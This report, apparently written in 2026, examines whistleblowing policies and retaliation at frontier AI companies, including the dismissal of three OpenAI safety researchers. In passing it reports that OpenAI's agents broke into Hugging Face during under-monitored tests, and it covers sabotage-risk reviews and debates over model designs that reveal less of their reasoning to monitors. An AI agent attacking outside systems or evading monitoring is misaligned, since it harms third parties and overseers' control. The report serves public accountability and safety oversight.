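Under the protocol Meta was developing in 2026, staff could report, confidentially or anonymously, breaches of its safety framework or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The recipients should understand a technical report, but the Chief AI Officer may have approved the decision the employee is complaining about. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar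 conflict of interest.

xAI has published no policy, though it has stated that its employees have protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It gave the Future of Life Institute a reason for secrecy in July 2025: the policy "Only applies to xAI employees". This is a poor reason, because the same is true of much of any company's whistleblowing policy, and outsiders include people deciding whether to work there. When the institute asked again that November, xAI left the explanation blank.

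Several of xAI's other answers changed in those four months. In July it said that management had to approve an investigation before it could begin and that the policy did not provide for anonymous reporting. In November it said that investigators could act independently, even against senior managers, and that employees could report anonymously. In July it also said that the policy covered credible safety concerns that broke no specific policy, but in November it selected only violations of law. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or different people may have interpreted the same document differently, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing it. The company did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute relied on its earlier answers.

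### What a rating of a document can show

Despite these problems, comparing documents is useful. A reader can establish that OpenAI's policy provides no appeal, or that Anthropic's published policy does not cover fraud, without inside knowledge of either company. Omissions also matter in practice, because an employee cannot hold a manager to a rule that does not exist. Ratings can put pressure on companies too. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, although he has an interest in saying so and gave no example.

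Readers can learn much less from a rating about whether a company keeps its promises. Two companies could publish the same ban on retaliation while one of them pushes out everyone who uses its hotline. Ratings are also a poor guide to what happens when two clauses conflict. OpenAI scores well for protecting good-faith reporters and for covering AI safety concerns, but a rater who marks these items separately may miss that most AI safety concerns lead to a review rather than an investigation.

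Longer policies may also have an advantage. A company gains points for each of the 29 items its policy satisfies, even if employees care mainly about who will read their report and whether that person can stop a release. AIWI partly solves this by marking some recommendations as critical, although choosing them requires judgment.

### What staff know and believe

A good reporting channel doesn't help an employee who has never heard of it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their whistleblowing policies, and it used this claim in its campaign to get the policies published.

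AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reported that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. In its anonymous survey of insiders, one respondent felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI's research also suggested that some employees thought a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel might be a trap.

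AIWI does not say in its account how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it found them, which companies they worked for, or what proportion gave each answer. "A large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. The findings show that some insiders have these worries, but not how common the worries are at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company.

The direction of any bias is also uncertain. People who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower support group, so AIWI may have overestimated the distrust. But people who seek out such a group have probably thought more about reporting than their colleagues, so ignorance of the procedures may be more common among the rest of the staff.

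One former insider gave AIWI a more specific reason for silence, saying that the company would automatically tell managers if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If this is accurate, employees could not learn how to report without attracting attention. This is a single account of an unnamed company, but the company could easily check whether its training system sends such notices and turn them off.

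AIWI made these claims in 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and before SB 53 required companies to inform covered employees of their rights. Awareness may have improved since then, at least among safety staff, but trust may not have, because employees can be informed of their legal rights and still not know how their managers will react.

The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to have at least one anonymous survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. In its 2026 entries on reporting culture, it cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. A useful survey would also test what employees know, for example by asking them who would receive a report about a senior executive and comparing their answers with the policy. An outside organization would have to run it, since employees who fear the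 hotline have little reason to be candid in a questionnaire from Human Resources.

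## Figures on how reporting channels are used and how often reporters suffer

No frontier AI company is known to publish regular figures on how many employees use its reporting channels or what happens to them afterwards. Finance has more data, and campaigners often cite two statistics from it, though both describe smaller groups than the campaigners' summaries suggest. According to those summaries, about three quarters of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, and over 90 per cent of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally.

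### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have released the number of reports they received, the share that were anonymous, or a summary of outcomes. They probably hold some of these numbers, since SB 53 requires large frontier developers to share covered employees' reports with their directors every quarter. The whistleblowing questions in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) do not cover how many reports a company received or their outcomes.

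Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how staff use its channel. In 2025 METR reviewed the company's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the documents it relied on. AIWI reports that Anthropic informally shared information about the use of its whistleblowing system for this review, and AIWI has urged the company to do so regularly.

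METR's question was a good one because an internal objection would have shown the reviewers where to look more closely, though an answer about one risk assessment could not show how often Anthropic's staff report concerns. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so outside reviewers have regular opportunities to ask the question again.

Anthropic gives no count of noncompliance reports in its log of updates to the RSP, but in October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some test tasks without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic attributed these findings to its own review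 and did not say whether any employee had reported them.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six. An employee who had reported the delay would have correctly identified a breach of a rule that the company later relaxed. In a simple total, that report would count the same as one about a concealed test result, so a useful count would have to separate reports by subject and outcome.

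AIWI also wants companies to publish retaliation rates, reporters' satisfaction with the process, and the share of reports made anonymously, which it treats as a sign of trust. That share is hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that staff fear their managers or that they trust the hotline to hide their names. Retaliation rates would be unreliable at a company with few reporters. If each reporter had a one in four chance of suffering retaliation, a company with ten reporters would still have about a 6 per cent chance of recording no cases.

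### How many whistleblowers first report internally

AIWI says that most insiders report internally first, citing a figure of 75 per cent for successful SEC cases in 2021. The law firm Jackson Lewis gives the figure more exactly in its summary of the SEC's annual report. About 60 per cent of award recipients were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. Of those insiders, over 75 per cent had either raised their concerns internally or known that people at the company were already aware of the violations.

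The group is therefore about 45 per cent of all recipients, and it includes an unknown number of people who never reported internally. It is also small. *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, counts 108 recipients that year, which implies about 65 insiders, about 50 of them in the group. The firm adds that the share of insiders receiving awards who had gone to the SEC without reporting internally had risen.

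The SEC's figure also leaves out everyone who reported internally and never went to the SEC, either because the company fixed the problem or because they gave up. Most people who do contact the SEC receive no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awards to 48 individuals. The report does not update the figure on internal reporting.

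Most employees probably tell someone at work first, and the true share may well be higher than 75 per cent because the SEC never hears from people whose companies resolved their concerns. The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower took part in the company's internal reporting system. This gives SEC tipsters a reason to report internally that AI employees reporting under SB 53 do not have.

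### Who appears in retaliation cases

The figure of over 90 per cent comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, a working paper by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and three colleagues. Kohn, Petit and colleagues collected reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. In 102 cases the record made clear how the employee had reported. In 91 per cent of these, the employee alleged retaliation solely for an internal report, in 5 per cent solely for a report to the government, and in 4 per cent for both.

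Of the 19 cases in which a decision on the merits found illegal retaliation, 18 involved people who had reported only internally and one involved someone who had reported both internally and externally.

AIWI has described the finding as 95 per cent of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC". The number matches both the 18 cases out of 19 and the share of the 102 employees who had reported internally at all. Both figures come from published legal decisions, not the SEC's records. Published decisions omit people who settled, never sued, or could not find a lawyer.

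Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal whistleblowers face "higher rates of retaliation" than those who report to the government. Schweller (2024), in *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*, quotes Kohn calling the rate "disproportionate". Schweller co-wrote the paper with Kohn, and all the co-authors work at Kohn's law firm, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). Kohn uses the data to argue for extending Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report internally. That reform is reasonable even if internal reporting isn't the riskier route, because many people who report internally suffer retaliation.

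### Why the share of cases does not measure the risk

Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct, 950 internally and 50 to a government agency, and ten per cent of each group suffer retaliation. Both routes are equally risky, but 95 of the 100 victims reported internally, only because more people used that route.

Comparing the risks of internal and external reporting requires knowing how many people used each route, at the same companies and over the same period. The relative risk of internal reporting is the ratio of internal to external cases divided by the ratio of internal to external reporters. Kohn and colleagues' percentages imply about 93 internal cases and 5 external ones, a ratio of 18.6 to 1, but the ratio of reporters is missing. The table shows how the relative risk would vary with that ratio if the published decisions captured the same proportion of retaliation in both groups.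 It leaves out people who used both routes.

| Share of reporters who reported internally | Risk of internal reporting compared with external |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.7 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | About equal |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

Kohn and colleagues do not give the number of people who used each route, so the 102 cases are compatible with internal reporting being either much more dangerous or much safer. Hotline records could not provide a full count either, because many employees tell their manager instead.

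There is still good reason to suspect that internal reporting is riskier. A company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips. Kohn and colleagues suggest that this anonymity has reduced retaliation against external whistleblowers. But companies may react more angrily to an employee who goes to a regulator, if they find out who it was. Knowing how many people used each route would not fully settle the question, because people may report different kinds of concern through each. If employees went to the government only with the most serious frauds, a difference in retaliation might reflect the seriousness of the accusation.

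### Internal hotlines and lawsuits

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous hotline. Stubben and Welch could see the type of each report and how managers handled it, but not the text or anyone's identity.

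Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Their regressions controlled for related company characteristics. They were testing whether many reports are a bad sign, because companies with more misconduct might receive more reports and later face more lawsuits, or a good one, because reports might let managers fix problems before anyone sued.

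*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of Stubben and Welch's study, which covered over 900 companies. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between companies) had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in total settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that more employees went to regulators at companies with more active systems.

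These are associations, and good management could explain part of them, because a well-run company may both encourage staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance and internal controls used their reporting systems less, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. Researchers can adjust statistically for some of this effect, but a company's culture is hard to measure.

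The study supports the fairly firm conclusion that a company with few reports should not assume it has few problems. A year without safety reports at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not be reassuring by itself.

### Whether to report internally first

The National Whistleblower Center, whose board Kohn chairs, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially when the company's legal department handles the reports. In a passage that AIWI quotes, the center warns that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". They also don't have to pass a complaint on to the government.

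The opposing argument is that the company can fix a problem soonest. A manager who learns that a test was skipped can have it run that afternoon and delay the release, whereas an official may need months to understand the evidence and may have no power to intervene. Stubben and Welch's results fit this argument, but lawsuits and fines are costs to the company and don't show how it treated the people who reported.

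The two positions are compatible, because internal reporting could be better for the company and the public but worse for the person who reports. AIWI suggests that an employee judge her own case by asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, whether fixing it would suit their commercial interests, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns before. An internal report makes most sense when the managers who receive it don't know about the danger and would want to. If they knew about it when they approved the release, a report would reveal her opposition and be unlikely to change their minds.

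The legal reason for reporting outside the company first is also weaker for many AI safety concerns than for securities fraud. Unlike Dodd-Frank, SB 53 can protect a covered employee even if she reports a catastrophic danger only inside the company. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before making a high-stakes internal report. This seems sounder than a general rule against reporting internally, because the lawyer can work out which law applies and help her preserve evidence of her report.

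### How far the figures apply to AI safety

Court cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies retaliate, because a dismissed employee can win only if a law protected the report. Before SB 53, an engineer in California dismissed for warning about a lawful but dangerous release would usually have had no claim. A study like Kohn's might have found no such cases even if these dismissals were common.

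AIWI expects AI employees to report internally at least as often as SEC whistleblowers do, because regulators know much less than the companies. This is plausible, particularly for dangers that don't break any law, since there may be no agency with the power to act on them. But if nearly all AI safety reports are internal, nearly all retaliation will follow internal reports, regardless of which route is riskier.

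Of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied, 54.9 per cent were about human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1 per cent were about workplace safety, and 0.7 per cent were about accounting and finance. A hotline that handles harassment complaints well may handle a technical warning about an AI model badly, because the person who receives it may not understand the evidence. Fast-growing companies also used their reporting systems less, and the leading AI developers are growing very quickly.

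Lawsuits are also a weak measure of whether an AI company deals with danger. They usually follow harm, so a company could ignore a warning about a rare catastrophe for years without being sued over it.

Finally, safety concerns are often disputed judgments. An accountant who finds a false invoice can compare it with the bank records, and whoever forged it has an obvious reason to silence her. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have the same test results as her manager but disagree with him about how much risk is acceptable. This could make retaliation less likely, since the manager has committed no crime and may regard such disagreements as part of the job. It could also make retaliation easier to hide, because he can say that she has poor judgment and move her to another project.

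An AI company could measure this kind of harm without waiting for a lawsuit by giving an outside reviewer confidential personnel records. The reviewer could compare employees who raised safety concerns with colleagues in similar roles who raised none, and count how many in each group had lost pay, responsibilities or their jobs a year later.

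## What happened to employees who raised concerns

No AI company is known to have commissioned such a comparison, so the public evidence of retaliation consists of individual cases, most of them at OpenAI. In the dismissals, the company and the employee largely agree on what the employee had been saying beforehand but disagree about the reason for the dismissal. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right because the company keeps the investigation file confidential.

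### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, about a month before its exit agreements became public. He worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control a future AI far more capable than people. OpenAI accused him of leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, on the same grounds. It adds that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped try to remove Sam Altman the previous November.

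Aschenbrenner says the document he shared was a harmless brainstorming paper that he gave to three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He thinks he was fired over a different document, a memo he sent to the board after a major security incident. It was about protecting OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by China. By his account, Human Resources gave him an official warning for sending the memo and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Before he was fired, interviewers asked him about his team's loyalty to the company. He says OpenAI then told him the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

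Mowshowitz concluded that, if these statements are true, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for being a whistleblower. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders about six months before he was fired. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark about the memo.

That remark would be valuable evidence under SB 53, which did not yet exist. An employee now has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and a company that had said the leak alone deserved a warning would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But SB 53 would protect the memo only if it described a catastrophic danger or a violation of law. In 2024, weak security was probably not illegal, and California law probably did not protect employees who reported it.

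### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

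No public evidence settles which account is true. Her dismissal after she objected is weak evidence for her account, because senior safety staff object to launches as part of their job, so almost any of them who is dismissed will have objected beforehand. The allegation of discrimination should be easier to test, since it concerns a particular colleague and presumably particular incidents. But OpenAI could not publish the evidence without also exposing the colleague.

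She might have had no legal claim even if she is right about the motive. Erotica for adults is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would protect her only if she had reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal, for example that children would be able to use the feature. OpenAI's own policy was broader. From 12 January it covered concerns about harm to customers and prohibited retaliation for raising them, but it is unclear whether she objected before or after that date, or whether she used a formal channel.

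### Two warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from the lawmakers' letter, which cites the New York Times.

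The warning proved apt. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The result somewhat overstates the monitors' ability, because their designers already knew what the attack looked like, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene.

Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees. Executives with the authority to act understood their warning and decided that speed mattered more. A formal report under OpenAI's policy might have ended the same way, because the reviewer asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and these executives apparently had that information.

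### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Other employees gave their warnings as they left. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly quit or lost their jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". KFGO reports that a researcher who left OpenAI wrote in the New York Times that the company's plan to show advertisements could lead it to manipulate users.

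Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much larger effect. Coxon, a researcher, resigned publicly days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some of the people developing AI saw a real chance that it would destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly supported him. KJZZ reports that the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Dario Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, which the Pacing the Frontier letter had already raised in July.

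Coxon's case did not involve retaliation. He left by choice, and the warning he became known for was an opinion about the technology, so he had little need for whistleblower law. Anthropic had also promised not to use non-disparagement terms against public criticism of its safety. Hubinger arguably took the greater risk, because Anthropic still controlled his pay and work. But employees who resign lose access to evidence. Coxon could describe what he had seen up to September, but he would not see the next model's test results.

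### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

According to Common Dreams, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization". They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a later Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

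The three had worked on a safety technique in which people read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, for signs that the model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve people's ability to check models this way. Wang and leaders of several AI companies were co-authors.

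By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

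Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

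On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

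### The reasons OpenAI gave

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Both say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

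Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported this immediately.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

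OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express. It said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct". The company has not published details of any violation.

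In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI held the meetings at the same time. This evidence is less convincing than it seems, because one leak investigation can uncover different violations by different people, and a company that fears leaks has a reason to hold the meetings simultaneously so that nobody can warn the others.

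Wang's case is harder to explain. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI did not object to her having access to the inbox. If so, it must have objected to something she did with that access or to something else, and it has not said what.

Because the disappearing messages have been deleted, OpenAI cannot use them to show that anyone revealed a secret, and Korbak and Balesni cannot use them to show that they kept to permitted subjects. No outside body is known to have examined the remaining evidence.

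### What happened by December

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to keep working with outside evaluators, and they warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed about monitoring and outside assessment, so the disagreement was partly about conduct rather than either side's stated safety goals.

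Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with a safety group, although no public evidence yet shows what the three shared. They set a deadline of 13 November. As of December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly, and none of the three is known to have sued.

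OpenAI did change how it works with outside evaluators. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with it as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data and unreleased models, and talk to researchers. In September Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell well short of that promise, and the three dismissed researchers agreed. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

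The rules on talking to staff matter most for whistleblowing. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI points out that assessors may ask to speak to more people, but an employee cannot use this arrangement to tell Apollo something without her managers knowing. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

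Korbak had asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. The new rules are clearer, but they give managers more control. OpenAI is not known to have changed its Raising Concerns Policy.

### The test of OpenAI's policy

Casar describes the three as whistleblowers. Korbak and Balesni defend their contacts with outsiders somewhat differently, saying OpenAI had authorized those contacts as part of their work. If it had, they need no special right to disclose information. If they exceeded their authority, as OpenAI says, their protection depends on whether any rule covers an employee who gives safety information to a private expert body.

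OpenAI's policy lets staff take concerns to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but METR and Redwood are private organizations, and unauthorized disclosure to a third party counts as Misconduct. The dispute therefore depends on what counted as unauthorized. A message from a manager telling Korbak to answer any question METR asked would strongly support him. A written instruction to use only Slack, or to keep model designs out of every conversation, would support OpenAI. The company says it had not approved Signal, but it is unclear whether it had told staff that using an unapproved app with an approved contact could get them fired.

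The policy protects the concerns they raised inside the company. Korbak's warnings about unreadable reasoning fit the definition of an AI Safety Concern, and OpenAI encourages employees to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first. If the warnings were the real reason for his dismissal, OpenAI broke its own ban on retaliation. The best evidence of the reason would be notes from the meeting where managers decided to dismiss him, but OpenAI could claim attorney-client privilege over some of them.

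The reason Wang reports for her removal concerns what she read, not whom she told, so her dispute hardly raises the question of who received the information. She too could argue that OpenAI used a minor violation to remove a critic. The Pacing the Frontier letter, which she signed in July, took its central idea from a word she had coined, according to the three researchers' letter.

### The test of SB 53

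SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect disclosures to outside safety organizations. A covered employee who gives METR evidence of a catastrophic danger therefore has no protection for that disclosure, however competent METR is to judge it. The content of the Signal chats does not change this. The OpenAI employee would be protected only if she had also told an authorized recipient and OpenAI had dismissed her for that.

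Korbak and Balesni would therefore do better to base a claim on their internal reports. Both worked on AI safety, so a court would probably treat them as covered employees. A senior executive with authority over Balesni could be a proper recipient of his concerns, and Pachocki might be one too. But Balesni would still have to show that he had disclosed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A court could see a proposal that companies avoid an entire class of designs as a contribution to a research debate. His claim would be much stronger if it rested on an email warning that a particular model could carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face, that its monitors would miss them, and that such an attack could disable hospitals.

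The researchers could avoid the casualty threshold if they had reported a violation of law. The new design might be a violation if it made impossible a kind of monitoring that OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened another possibility on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards and misled people about this.

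If that theory succeeds, an employee who reports reckless testing may be disclosing a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 could protect her without requiring an estimate of deaths. She might not have to wait for a judgment, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that what she saw was illegal. The theory would help the three less, because they were mostly worried about designs that OpenAI might adopt later.

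The three researchers would also have to connect their reports to the dismissals. The timing helps OpenAI, which tolerated their criticism for months and acted only after a leak inquiry, but the lack of written reasons for the dismissals helps the researchers. The most useful missing fact may be how OpenAI treated the other employees its investigators questioned. If some of them had never criticized the company and kept their jobs despite using Signal with outsiders, OpenAI would find it hard to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the three even without their reports. If it dismissed everyone it caught doing the same thing, the researchers' case would be much weaker.

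### The test of the Right to Warn principles

METR is close to the independent expert organization the Right to Warn signatories wanted, although OpenAI's agreements with it were never meant to give staff a reporting channel. The letter's third principle would let employees raise risk-related concerns with such an organization as long as they protected trade secrets. Balesni's conduct, as he describes it, fits that principle exactly.

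Whether the third principle protects the messages depends on what they contained. Suppose one said that OpenAI was considering designs that would make its models harder to monitor, and that managers were resisting a promise to avoid them. The principle would protect that message because the information, though confidential, would not help anyone copy a model. It would not protect details of how the designs worked, because those would be trade secrets.

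An employee who had revealed such details would have to rely on the fourth principle, which covers confidential information published after other processes have failed. On the known facts, it would probably not help, because Balesni had access to a board member and a senior executive, and the discussion was still going on in August. None of the three is known to have filed a report through the Integrity Line and waited for an answer. They deny disclosing any secrets, so they do not claim that they went public because OpenAI ignored them.

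### Security and the need for expert recipients

OpenAI has a strong case for protecting its model designs. A competitor or a foreign government could gain a lot from learning how a new architecture works, and if the design is dangerous, a leak could also help others build it. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR because the risk of a leak was too high. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry about spying. Federal prosecutors had charged a former engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge has no known connection with the three.

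The company can add that the employees had authorized routes. They could have gone to Compliance, the Integrity Line, the attorney general or Congress, and Korbak already had an approved Slack connection to METR's contractor. An employer that has just suffered a leak cannot easily accept disappearing messages between its staff and the suspected source. Korbak replies that such messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is a fair answer to a suspicion of spying but doesn't explain why the approved channel wasn't enough. A better answer might be that managers can read Slack, and an auditor may need to hear things that employees wouldn't say in front of managers.

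Critics argue that employees who use the authorized channels may not reach anyone who can judge the risk. Few people outside the companies and groups such as METR and Redwood have the expertise to decide whether a new architecture will hide a model's reasoning. Compliance staff can consult experts, but those experts may be the people who chose the design. Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas, but he complains that OpenAI answered his with little more than public information and redacted messages. Congress has also had trouble getting information. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention that two employees had warned about poor monitoring, according to the lawmakers.

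In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) note that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that included outside auditing. They argue that under voluntary rules, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Koch is an advocate, but Hindustan Times gives the point some support, reporting that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from an embedded pilot.

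The two cases conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's security argument justifies keeping designs secret, but employees can tell an auditor most of what it needs to know about management's decisions without revealing those designs. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a reasonable model because it permits sharing except in named categories, so an engineer can work out beforehand what would get her into trouble. At OpenAI, even the researcher responsible for talking to METR says he did not know what he had done wrong.

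### What such cases can show

The three dismissals show that an AI company may ask to inspect personal phones when investigating a leak, which weakens the usual advice to use a personal device for sensitive conversations. They also show that an employee can lose her job without receiving a written reason. They cannot show how often OpenAI retaliates, or whether it does so more than its competitors.

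The cases that become public are not representative. When a manager acts on an engineer's warning, neither has any reason to tell a journalist, and an NDA may forbid it. The two warnings before the Hugging Face attack became news largely because the attack happened. If the executives had listened, the warnings would probably have stayed secret and been missing from lists like this one.

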